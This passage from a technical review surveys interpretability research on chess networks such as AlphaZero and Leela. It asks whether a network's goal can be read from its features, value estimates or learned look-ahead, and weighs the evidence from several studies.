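They then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they compared the activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games and kept a concept only if it contained information found in the first set but not the second. To test teachability, they checked whether another AI system with no prior knowledge of the concept could learn it and use it to solve a task.

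In one example, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

In the final test, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. Their comments suggested that they understood its plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of human chess.

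This is good evidence that people can learn some of what is encoded in AlphaZero, even where they had no name for it. It is weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts the method found. The study had only four players, and comparing their results with their own earlier ones can't distinguish learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The filters also selected for concepts that are easy to learn, so the study can't be used to estimate how many others people would be unable to learn.

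Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero's final goal is always the best possible result, and did not try to infer this goal. They assumed that AlphaZero also has temporary aims in particular positions, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. The concepts they found concern these temporary aims.

### Decomposing Leela into features

Lin and colleagues aimed to cover a whole network, BT4, with a sparse decomposition. It has 16,384 features for each feed-forward step and the same number for each attention step, or nearly half a million over 15 layers. At each step, 30 features are active on any one square.

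The three chess players who rated samples of these features gave the feed-forward features an average of 4.15 out of 5 for consistency and the attention features 3.73. Ordinary neurons scored 2.05. The features also seemed to represent more complex things than neurons did, with complexity scores of 2.25 and 2.54 compared with 1.45, but these are still low on a 5-point scale.

Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for about twenty features and measured how well each rule matched the squares on which its feature was active. The layers in the table run from 0 to 14.

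| What the rule describes | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A threat of mate in one by the enemy queen | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Any square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
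| Any square, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The simplest rules fit best. Lin and colleagues explain the low recall of some features by feature splitting, in which several features each respond to only some cases of the same concept. A feature's label can also be more specific than its rule. Lin and colleagues label the layer 13 feature as a target for checkmate, but their rule tests only for check. Anyone looking for the goal "give checkmate" would need to know whether the feature detects check or checkmate.

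The feature for predicted values above 0.8, which Lin and colleagues label "High Value", looks most like a representation of winning. It tends to be active all over the board when the network expects to win. But the rule compares it with the network's own forecast, and the feature is in the last layer, immediately before the output heads. It may simply be part of how the network reports that forecast. A match with the rule can't show whether the policy head uses it too. (The next section considers how a forecast could affect the choice of move.)

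The decomposition is also incomplete. The learned features account for more than 60% of the variance in every layer's output, but they reconstruct the attention steps in the middle layers less well than the rest. Some features have no obvious meaning, and language models can't yet label them reliably. Researchers could therefore miss a rarely used preference, either because the features don't capture it or because they can't interpret the features that do.

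### A mate in one that the network nearly missed

Lin and colleagues used the features to investigate a mistake by BT4. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. The mistake was unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

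The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook on f7 does not defend that square. Both facts affected the network's choice. When Lin and colleagues stopped three attention features from carrying information from d3 to h7, the probability the network gave the mating move fell to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability fell to 9.3%.

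The cause of the hesitation was less obvious. With White's g2 pawn removed, the network gave the mate a probability of 91.7%, although the pawn plays no part in the mate. Deleting the feature that marked this pawn had almost the same effect, raising the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence.

The interventions support this explanation only in part. Deleting the pawn feature weakened another feature, connected with exchanging queens, by 37%. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, while deleting the pawn feature raised it by about 62. The pawn feature clearly matters, but most of its effect is still unexplained.

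The example is also ambiguous evidence about the network's goal. Preferring the pawn capture is an error if the goal is to give checkmate as soon as possible, but not if the goal is only to win and the capture also wins. The features help explain how the network reached its probabilities, but they don't distinguish between these two goals.

### Human concepts in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, are more pessimistic about how well human concepts describe what happens inside a network. They studied the largest of the transformers that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations, probing it for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their best probes recognised some of these concepts with up to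 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network becomes increasingly alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. They applied probes trained on ordinary chess to 240 Chess960 positions labelled by expert players. The paper describes a drop in performance of 10–20%, but in its detailed results the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and is usually below 10. They attribute the drop to memorised patterns in the network. But a probe trained only on ordinary positions may itself have learned patterns that are common there, so either the network or the probe could be responsible.

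The fall in accuracy in deeper layers is more striking, but one possible explanation is that the concepts are still there in a form the probes can't read, as in Othello. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more powerful probe that reads the whole sequence at once, but even on ordinary chess it scored only 57% to 67%, compared with 71% to 86% for the simple probes. That suggests it had too few examples to learn from, so its failure in the deeper layers isn't very informative.

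The network may also have stopped using the concepts by then. For example, a knight outpost is a reason to move a knight. Once the network has used the outpost to choose a move, it needs to represent the move but may no longer need to represent the outpost. This would fit the results from AlphaZero, where information about threats became harder to read in later layers, and from BT4, where some last-layer features represent the preferred move and the forecast. Those features are easy to understand, but they wouldn't appear on a list of strategic concepts.

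The third possibility is that the deeper layers contain concepts people don't have. Schut and colleagues' results make this plausible for AlphaZero, but low accuracy on six human concepts can't distinguish it from the other explanations.

### Why a list of features is not a goal

Game-playing networks clearly contain some abstractions that people can understand. Othello-GPT represents nearly the whole board in a form that people can read and edit, and BT4 has features that match simple chess rules almost perfectly. In chess, however, researchers can interpret only part of what a network represents. Some of the rest is understandable but unnamed, since Nanda found a better label for one concept and grandmasters seem to have learned others from examples. Nobody has shown that all of the rest is understandable, and the largest gaps are in the later layers, where a network selects its move.

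Even a complete list of named features would not be enough to identify the network's goal. Othello-GPT represents the board almost perfectly, and this representation affects its moves. But it was trained on random games, so nothing in its training favoured winning. Someone who saw only its features for "mine" and "yours" might well guess that it was trying to collect discs.

Two chess networks, one trained to win and the other to lose, would both need to recognise checks, undefended pieces and threats of mate. The first would use this information to avoid being mated, and the second to get mated. The networks might have nearly identical features but differ in how those features raised or lowered the probability of each move.

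A list of features also doesn't show whether a network pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else. King safety predicts AlphaZero's evaluations, but we would expect that even if the network valued safety only as a means to winning. To tell the difference, a researcher could look for positions where a safer king no longer improves the result and check whether the king safety feature still affects the move.

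If a network compares moves by a common standard, some of the same features should matter for different moves. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two preferred moves in a position. The average overlap they report corresponds to about 13 shared features. This is far more than chance would produce, and even one shared feature could be enough to represent how good a move is. But features can be shared for other reasons, and the overlap was about twice as large when both moves started from the same square.

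## Reading the goal from the network's evaluation of positions

If a chess network compares moves by a common standard, a researcher might learn its goal by finding that standard and seeing what satisfies it best. The standard would be a value function, which assigns each position the reward a player can expect from there on. One proposal is that a value function that leads to a goal must rise as the goal comes nearer. A researcher could then start from any position, keep moving to a neighbouring position with a higher value, and find the goal at the highest point. T82 already has an output that evaluates positions, so the proposal looks easy to try.

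### From values to rewards

The mathematics behind the proposal is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow it. As before, $s$ is a position, $a$ a move and $s'$ the position after the opponent's reply. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the best play can expect from $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the return if the player begins with $a$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. Then

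$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the move leads to $s'$, and $V$ is zero once the game is over. These probabilities are the dynamics of the game. Someone who knows them, along with $Q$ and $V$, can solve for the average reward of any move:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

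The network's evaluation of positions can reveal more about its goal than a record of its moves. Potential shaping, for example, changes the values of positions but not the best moves, so values can distinguish between rewards that lead to the same moves. In chess, the dynamics depend on how the opponent chooses a reply as well as on the rules.

Climbing skips the subtraction and works well when every step towards the goal raises the value. *World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James, 2022) uses a small grid of four connected rooms in which each step gives a reward of $-0.1$ and stopping on the right square gives 10. A square $n$ steps from the target therefore has a value of $10-0.1n$, so repeatedly moving to a square with a higher value leads to the target.

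### A rook ending without a slope

Chess has no penalty for each move. Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a7, Black has only a king on h8, and it is White's move. Let a win be worth 1 and a draw 0, with no reward before the game ends. Moving the rook to a8 gives mate. Moving it to b7 forces Black's king to g8, and the rook then mates on b8. Moving it to g7 is a blunder that draws by stalemate, because Black isn't in check but has no legal move.

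| White's move | What follows | $Q$ if $\gamma=1$ | $V$ of the next position | Reward recovered | $Q$ if $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to a8 | Mate | 1 | 0 (game over) | 1 | 1 |
| Rook to b7 | Mate one move later | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rook to g7 | Stalemate | 0 | 0 (game over) | 0 | 0 |

Without a discount, the subtraction correctly assigns the reward to the mating move, but climbing doesn't find it. The longest wins with king and rook against king take 16 moves with best play, and their starting positions have the same value as this one. So does any middlegame that perfect play would win. All won positions therefore share the highest value, and a climber who reaches any of them has no reason to continue towards checkmate. A player who relied on these values alone might move the rook back and forth until the fifty-move rule made the game a draw.

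To do the subtraction, a researcher also needs the value of each move. If they know only the values of positions, a flat value of 1 is consistent with a reward of 0 for mate. The rook move to b7 would satisfy the equation by itself, since a reward of 0 plus a value of 1 for the next position gives 1, and the equation requires only that no other move does better.

In principle, the fifty-move rule resolves this. When only one move remains before the draw, a position is worth 1 if White can mate immediately and 0 otherwise, so the difference in value must come from the mate. T82's input includes the count towards the draw, but positions this close to the limit are presumably rare in its training games, so its forecasts for them may be unreliable.

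With a discount, the value again increases as mate gets closer, so following increases in value would lead to mate. With $\gamma=0.99$, a position in which White can force mate on the $n$th move is worth $0.99^{\,n-1}$. The value is 0.86 when mate is 16 moves away, and it rises with every good move until White gives mate.

But the discount also changes the goal. With this discount, a certain win that takes 40 moves is worth about 0.68, while a gamble that gives immediate mate 70% of the time and otherwise a draw is worth 0.70. The player should therefore gamble, whereas someone who only wants to win should take the certain win. A researcher who finds a slope in a network's values might therefore conclude that the network is pursuing quick wins.

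That conclusion could be wrong, because imperfect play produces the same slope. Suppose there is no discount, but each extra move carries a 1% chance of turning the win into a draw. The probability of winning is then $0.99^{\,n-1}$, as before. T82's value head learned to predict the results of games between imperfect players, and a win counted the same however long it took. If its forecast rises as mate approaches, the simplest explanation is that the winning side has fewer chances left to make a mistake.

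For the same reason, the positions with the highest forecasts need not be close to checkmate. A position with an extra queen and no danger might score as high as one with a difficult mate in two. This fits findings from inside such networks. Extra pieces raise AlphaZero's evaluations, and BT4's "High Value" feature responds to promising positions in general.

### Winning slowly

Users of Leela have complained that it takes too long to finish won games, a behavior they call "trolling". In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, one user reports that a recent network played aimlessly in a very simple queen ending and took as long as possible to win it. The engine had access to endgame tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces.

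A contributor to another thread, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, attributes such play to the difference between finding a winning line and finding the shortest one. In a tournament, it doesn't matter whether mate takes 10 moves or 30. But another contributor points out that a version of Komodo, another chess engine, played the same way, and that its developers blamed the combination of tree search and tablebases. These are anecdotes about whole engines, so they are weak evidence about Leela's network. Tablebases that give results without the distance to mate would produce the same plateau, even if the network had some preference for speed.

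Leela's developers later added the third output head, which estimates the remaining length of the game (*On the Road to Perfection?*, 2021). In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson writes that it doesn't seem to make Leela stronger but tends to reduce the trolling. We would expect this if Leela had been choosing among moves that all win.

Lc0, Leela's engine program, can use this estimate in its search. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the search considers the length of the game only when its evaluation of a position is above 0.80 or below −0.80, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. With the listed settings, the bonus for a shorter win or a longer loss is at most 0.03. Game length is therefore little more than a tie-breaker, and the preference is in the search code rather than the value head.

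A researcher could use the game-length output to restore the missing slope by considering only positions that T82 predicts it will win and following the predicted length down to zero. This would probably lead to checkmates, but it would show only that the network can estimate how close the end is, not that it is trying to reach it. The policy head doesn't receive the game-length estimate in a single pass. It could have learned to prefer quick wins during training if the searches it learned to imitate used the bonus, which Sandmann and colleagues describe as optional.

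### What the code contributes to the goal

The search code also scores finished positions itself, as Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* confirms. According to Sandmann and colleagues, it does this both in ordinary play and in the self-play games that produce training data.

Checkmate may not have the highest value in T82's value function. The value head learns from positions in which a player made a move, and nobody can move after checkmate, so it has probably never been trained on a checkmated position. It may still give a sensible forecast for one, because such positions resemble others it was trained on, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

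By default, when the search finds a move that gives checkmate, it can mark the current position as decided and stop relying on the network's evaluation, even before the game ends. The search's value for checkmate can also cause an error in the reward calculation. In the Bellman equation, a finished game has a value of 0 because no reward remains, but Leela's search gives checkmate the value of a win. Using that value in the subtraction for the rook ending would give $1-1=0$, which wrongly implies that checkmate earns no reward.

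The code also ranks the possible results. Nothing in the value head's three probabilities marks a win as better than a loss. The search makes that choice when it calculates $w-l$. To climb the value head, a researcher would first have to decide whether to maximise $w$, $w-l$ or the probability of avoiding a loss, which means choosing a goal in advance. (AlphaZero's single output already contains a ranking, because its training labels did.)

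Users can change Leela's ranking with a setting for the worth of a draw. The standard value is 0, halfway between a loss and a win. A value of −1 makes a draw as bad as a loss for White, as in an Armageddon game, in which Black needs only a draw to win the match. If the setting is $\delta$, the search in effect maximises

$$w+\delta d-l=2\left(w+\frac{1+\delta}{2}\,d\right)-1,$$

so the draw weight $t$ from earlier is $(1+\delta)/2$ for White. Suppose White has to choose between the fortress and the gamble. With $\delta=0$, the fortress scores −0.19 and the gamble −0.50. With $\delta=-1$, the fortress scores −0.96 and the gamble −0.80. The engine's preference switches, although every weight in the network stays the same.

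For the complete engine, then, an important part of the goal is outside the weights. The policy head's goal is a separate question. When T82 chooses a move in a single pass, it can't use the search code or even the output of its value head, so any preference for wins over draws must come from what training put into the policy head and the layers beneath it. The outputs of the two heads can also conflict (the next section gives examples).

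### Values for every possible goal

The three forecasts for a win, a draw and a loss partly separate what a player can achieve from what it prefers. Nangue Tasse and colleagues separate the two much further with a world value function. An ordinary value function estimates how well an agent can do at one task. A world value function $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ also takes a goal $g$ as input and estimates the return from action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent is trying to end up in $g$.

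To learn it, the agent keeps a list of every state in which an episode has ended and treats each as a possible goal. For each goal on the list, it learns from a modified reward:

$$\bar R=\begin{cases}\text{a large penalty} & \text{if the episode ends anywhere other than } g,\\ \text{the usual reward} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty teaches the agent how to reach each particular goal, including ones that are useless for its current task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that, in a world without randomness, an optimal world value function contains a way to reach every reachable goal. The agent can still recover the values for its current task by taking the largest value over all goals:

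$$Q(s,a)=\max_g \bar Q(s,g,a).$$

They trained an agent in the four rooms to go to the middle of either the top-left or the bottom-right room. They then gave it the rewards for two new tasks, reaching a hallway and reaching the bottom of the grid. The agent could calculate how to do both without further training.

They also used the Bellman equation to work out the dynamics, or where each move leads, from the rewards and the values for every goal. Some answers were wrong when they used all the squares on the grid, because the agent had not learned every value accurately. Restricting the calculation to nearby squares fixed this.

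Such an agent's values are organised by goal, so a researcher could read its goal relatively easily by looking up which goals have the highest values in the current task. This works because the designers built the list of goals into the agent and trained it to evaluate each one. T82 was not trained this way, and there is no reason to expect its activations to contain a similar table of values for each goal.

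The difference shows if we try to make Leela lose on purpose by replacing $w-l$ with $l-w$. The value head's $l$ is the probability of losing when both sides are trying to win. If White can force Black to give mate, the position might still have a high $w-l$ for White, so a player maximizing $l-w$ would miss the chance to lose. A world value function would include the value of losing on purpose, because the agent would have learned how to do it. However, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested only small, deterministic grids and left random and more complex environments to future work. Chess also has an opponent who tries to prevent the player from reaching most of its goals.

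### Climbing from an arbitrary input

So far, the climber has moved between real positions. A researcher could instead use the network's own gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect an output. Starting from some input $x$, they would repeat

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x},$$

where $v$ is the chosen output and $\eta$ is a small step size. The result would be an input that the network rates as highly as possible, and the researcher could look at it to see what the network "wants".

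This is difficult because most inputs aren't chess positions. T82's input has twelve yes-or-no numbers for each square, one for each type and colour of piece. Changing them in small steps produces fractions of pieces, such as 0.4 of a queen and 0.3 of a knight on the same square. Rounding the fractions doesn't ensure that each side has exactly one king or that no pawn is on the first rank. The board's 768 numbers have about $10^{231}$ possible settings. By Tromp's estimate of the number of legal positions, fewer than one setting in $10^{186}$ is legal, even before we consider whether the seven earlier positions in the input could have led to the current one.

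Suppose the climb ends with a board that has twenty white queens and no black king. Training never corrected the network's forecasts for such boards, so a high forecast may be meaningless and isn't good evidence that T82 aims to capture the king or collect queens. Very strong steering has the same problem.

The researcher could avoid impossible boards by making only legal changes, such as playing a move or adding a piece and checking the result, but the plateau would remain. When the forecast probability of a win is 0.999, its slope with respect to the score from which the network calculates it is only $0.999\times0.001$, or about 0.001. The researcher could maximise the score instead, since it can keep rising after the probability is almost 1. That would lead to positions with an especially high forecast probability of a win, perhaps more because they are easy to recognise as wins than because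 they are close to mate.

Input optimisation could still suggest hypotheses. If many climbs through legal positions ended with an exposed enemy king, a researcher would have reason to test whether T82 seeks attacks even when a quiet move wins more reliably. The test would have to use real positions.

### Searching for values in a policy network

Some game networks output only moves. Even in a network like T82, the evaluation that affects the choice of move may differ from the value head's output. In either case, a researcher needs to search the activations for a value estimate, which may not exist.

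In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this with agents that play Pong. They mainly studied an agent made of two separate convolutional networks, one that chose actions and one that estimated values. They hoped to find a value estimate in both networks without telling the probe which situations were good.

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a situation worth $v$ to one player is worth $-v$ to the other. They therefore recorded each moment of a game from both players' points of view and trained a probe to give the two views opposite numbers. An extra term in the training loss prevented the probe from giving 0 to everything. They adapted this method from contrast-consistent search, which others had developed to look for a language model's knowledge by comparing opposite answers to the same question.

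The probe had some success in the late layers of the value network, but in the policy network it tended to detect which side of the screen the ball was on or which side it was approaching. Both properties change sign when the players swap places, so they satisfy the condition as well as the value does. Changing the weight of the additional term didn't help much.

Probes trained on the value network's outputs did find value information in the policy network. But these probes were trained to look for that information, so the result shows only that it was present. The agents were also poor at judging their own prospects, as their forecasts usually stayed about even until the ball had passed one of the players. Dumas and colleagues describe the work as an initial exploration and did not measure how accurately their probes predicted either the actual returns or the agent's own value estimates.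 The work therefore gives little reason to think that policy networks lack a value estimate, or that they use one.

Chess would present the same difficulty. The chance of winning isn't the only thing that is good for White when it is bad for Black, since a material advantage is too. A probe trained only to give opposite numbers for the two players could end up measuring material, king safety or mobility. To separate these from the chance of winning, a researcher would need positions in which they conflict with it, such as sound sacrifices.

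For games without an opponent, notes by Klassert, one of the paper's authors, suggest comparing policies instead. The researcher would take a skilled agent and make several worse versions of it by adding noise to its actions. They would then train probes so that the value estimate $\hat V$ for the original policy $\pi$ is never lower than the estimate for a noisy version $\pi_i$:

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)\ge \hat V^{\pi_i}(s)\quad\text{for every situation } s.$$

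The team did not test this condition. Its advantage is that the researcher doesn't need to know the goal. If an agent is very good at something, even losing, random errors should usually make it worse at it. But errors also reduce many other quantities. A strong chess network that made occasional random moves would lose more material as well as more games, so this condition wouldn't distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of keeping material either.

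The notes also propose making the probe agree with the Bellman equation or with the returns the agent receives. Both would narrow the search considerably, but they require the true rewards. One reader objected that using them feels like cheating. A researcher who doesn't know the goal can at best try the rewards for several candidate goals and see which gives the most accurate probe. In chess, "win" and "avoid losing" would both give accurate probes, because positions that are good for one are usually good for the other.

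Work on language models gives some indirect evidence that a network trained to act also estimates how likely it is to succeed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* presents a training method that estimates expected reward from the internal states of the model producing the answers, instead of training another large network to do so, and performs about as well as existing methods. Jiang (2026), announcing the study *The Value Axis*, reports that a single direction in language models' activations tracks their chance of reaching a goal and affects their confidence in mathematics and coding. Researchers usually know what counts as success in such tasks. If a chess network's goal is unknown, a direction that tracks success would be useful only if researchers could work out what the network was succeeding at.

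## Looking for planning inside the network

If a chess network plans, its plans might reveal its goal. A planner works out where several moves would lead and compares the results. In the fortress position, it would have to compare a move that probably draws with one that has a small chance of winning and a larger chance of losing. If researchers found both predicted results in the activations, along with the step that ranks them, they could learn a lot about the goal from the ranking.

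Jenner and colleagues distinguish two abilities that people often call planning. Look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. Search also involves comparing different lines of play. A network might look ahead along one promising line and, if that line fails, choose a move that is usually safe. Because this network never compares lines, a researcher would not find such a comparison in its internals.

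### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth suggests using a system's internal search to change its goal as well as to read it. He calls this retargeting the search. The proposal assumes that the system has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, and that training has produced a general-purpose search process that could work towards many different targets. A researcher would find both and make the concept the target of the search. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail.

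Reading a goal in this way also depends on the second assumption. If the search process and its target are separate, a researcher can look at what currently occupies the target's place, but if they are mixed together, there may be no such place.

In Leela's engine, the external search is partly separate from its target, since a setting controls how much a draw is worth. But the policy head still determines which moves the search tries first, and it learned this from searches aimed at winning.

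Suppose someone gives the engine a new goal in a position with two legal moves. The policy head gives the first move a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.001. The second is excellent for the new goal, while the first is worth 0, and the search also assumes a value of 0 for any move it has not tried. By the search formula, it will try the second move only when

$$\frac{0.001}{1} > \frac{0.999}{1+N_1},$$

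where $N_1$ is the number of times it has tried the first. That takes almost a thousand tries. With the 400 simulations that Ruoss and colleagues used in their tournament, the search would never find the better move.

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* similarly argues that if someone retargeted Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win would no longer help. Another commenter argues that a system with limited computing power can consider only a few plans, so planning well depends mostly on generating good ones, and changing the target might not be enough. Wentworth replies that some shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination in a maze. In chess, knowing how knights move would help with any goal, while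 knowing that an extra queen usually wins would be useful only for some.

### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in positions that seemed especially likely to require it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since recognising a familiar pattern might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that T82 failed, because they would not have known which line to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

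They also used the weaker network to choose the altered positions for patching. They looked for small changes to the board that had a large effect on T82's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. Patching would then pick out whatever allowed T82 to do better than the weaker network.

The importance of h4 in the knight-sacrifice puzzle was typical. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next piece would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues patched the most influential square in each puzzle from among the 61 that had no obvious reason to matter. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

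The layer 12 attention head that passes information from h4 to g6 does the same for the corresponding squares in other puzzles. Deleting the single attention weight between those squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Deleting all the head's other weights had much less effect.

Other heads seem to help compute what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. When the player's second move in the solution was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing information from the move's destination to any square except the one the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but these heads could no longer use the rook's new position to compute the move's effects. In 60%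 of the puzzles with longer solutions, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Their probe for this future move, which reached 92% accuracy, works in much the same way as the layer 12 head. Given the destination $t_1$ of the first move, it estimates the probability that the player's next move will end on square $y$:

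$$\Pr(y\mid t_1)=\text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}+c\right),$$

where $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations on the two squares, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities.

Together, these results are good evidence that T82 uses information about future moves in difficult tactical positions, but they provide much less evidence about how it does so. In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner says that the network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might evaluate each possible move by considering what could follow. Only the second method compares moves by their consequences. He adds that some puzzles showed almost no effect. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made the network play worse, but so did other changes. He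 and his colleagues had not shown that inserting a different future move would make the network choose a first move to match.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended this work and reports that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead. This counts both players' moves, starting with the one the network is about to make, so the seventh move is the network's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh, their accuracy was low, though still better than on a network with random weights. Seven moves is therefore close to the limit of what Cruz could detect, and the network probably doesn't usually look that far ahead.

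Some of the same components seem to work at different depths in a line of moves. The layer 12 head carries information best when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, whether this happens at the start of the line or later. That would be surprising if the network had learned a separate rule for each depth. The head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. This difference doesn't show that the network's goal is to give checkmate, because recognising forced mates would also help a network whose goal is only to win.

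To find out whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves that led to different continuations. The network gave each move a probability of about one half. When he patched the destination of the player's second move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines.

But we would also expect this effect from a network that evaluates each line separately. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move makes the others more likely. Such a network might compare moves only at the end, when it converts their scores into probabilities. To infer the goal, a researcher would still have to find out what made each line's score high.

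Jenner told Filan about an informal test that bears more directly on how the network evaluates alternatives. In a few positions with two ways to begin a mating attack, he and his colleagues interfered with one, and the network still forecast a win. When they interfered with both, the forecast fell by more than the two separate effects combined. We would expect this if the network rates a position as winning when either attack works. They never turned the test into a systematic experiment, partly because suitable positions are hard to find automatically.

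### Calculation or familiar patterns

In the online discussion of Jenner and colleagues' work, the commenter p.b. argued that the network might be recognising patterns that span several moves. For instance, it could learn that a knight move to g6 often works when the enemy king is on h8, another piece controls g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can return to h6 and block the mate. A network that relied on this pattern would need information about h4, so patching that square would affect its choice even if the network never worked through the moves.

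p.b. argued that, in an unfamiliar position, a network that calculates could combine what it has learned about rook checks and bishop moves to find a defence it had never encountered in this pattern, while one that relies on stored patterns would need to have encountered something similar in training. Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for their mirror image, for any rook mate, or for any attack that a blocking piece can stop. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seem to be involved in many different positions.

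p.b. then tested Leela on problems by chess composers, which tend to look unlike ordinary games. The reasoning was that a network that finds a move by calculating the mate should also forecast a win. From 193,704 compositions, p.b. selected 1,895 with normal rules and only one winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. In the mating problems, it forecast a win probability of about 40% when its move was right and about 30% when it was wrong.

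The length of the mate made no difference to the forecast for solved problems. The network was also better at finding the first move of longer mates, which are normally harder to calculate. When White was far behind in material, the average forecast fell to about zero even for problems the network had solved. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't explain much of the network's skill, though it might contribute occasionally.

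Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that the network often gets the first move right because it looks natural, without finding out why it works. He and his colleagues had tried to avoid this by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But he agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

The test is fairly strong evidence that the network doesn't reliably calculate composed mates to the end. It is weaker evidence about the puzzles Jenner and colleagues studied, partly because the network's forecasts may be unreliable in positions as unusual as the composed ones. Cruz says his experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

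Whether the network plans affects how a researcher can infer its goal. If the network calculates that a knight move leads to mate, a researcher might find a representation of the final position and investigate why it counts as good. If the network has instead learned that the knight move usually works in similar positions, it may not represent any outcome. Training selected patterns that led to good search results, but those patterns need not contain the standard used to select them.

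### Solutions that the last layers discard

Even when look-ahead finds a winning line, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer gives the correct move but the final output doesn't. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that they required T82 to fail the puzzle. They also required T82 to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. T82 could therefore continue the winning line if someone else started it.

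They found 8,648 such puzzles, while T82 solved 23,601 of the puzzles that passed the filters. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and most of the correct first moves were checks or captures. In 68.3%, T82 played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

Some intermediate layers could be right by accident. For instance, early layers tend to favour captures, so they will solve some puzzles whose answer is a capture. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the first choice after the network's last attention step, and only the final feed-forward step displaced it.

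Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, with similar but somewhat weaker results. Probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, T82 gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8%. Deleting the single attention weight that connects that move with the mating move reduced the probability to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was helping the correct move, but something else outweighed it.

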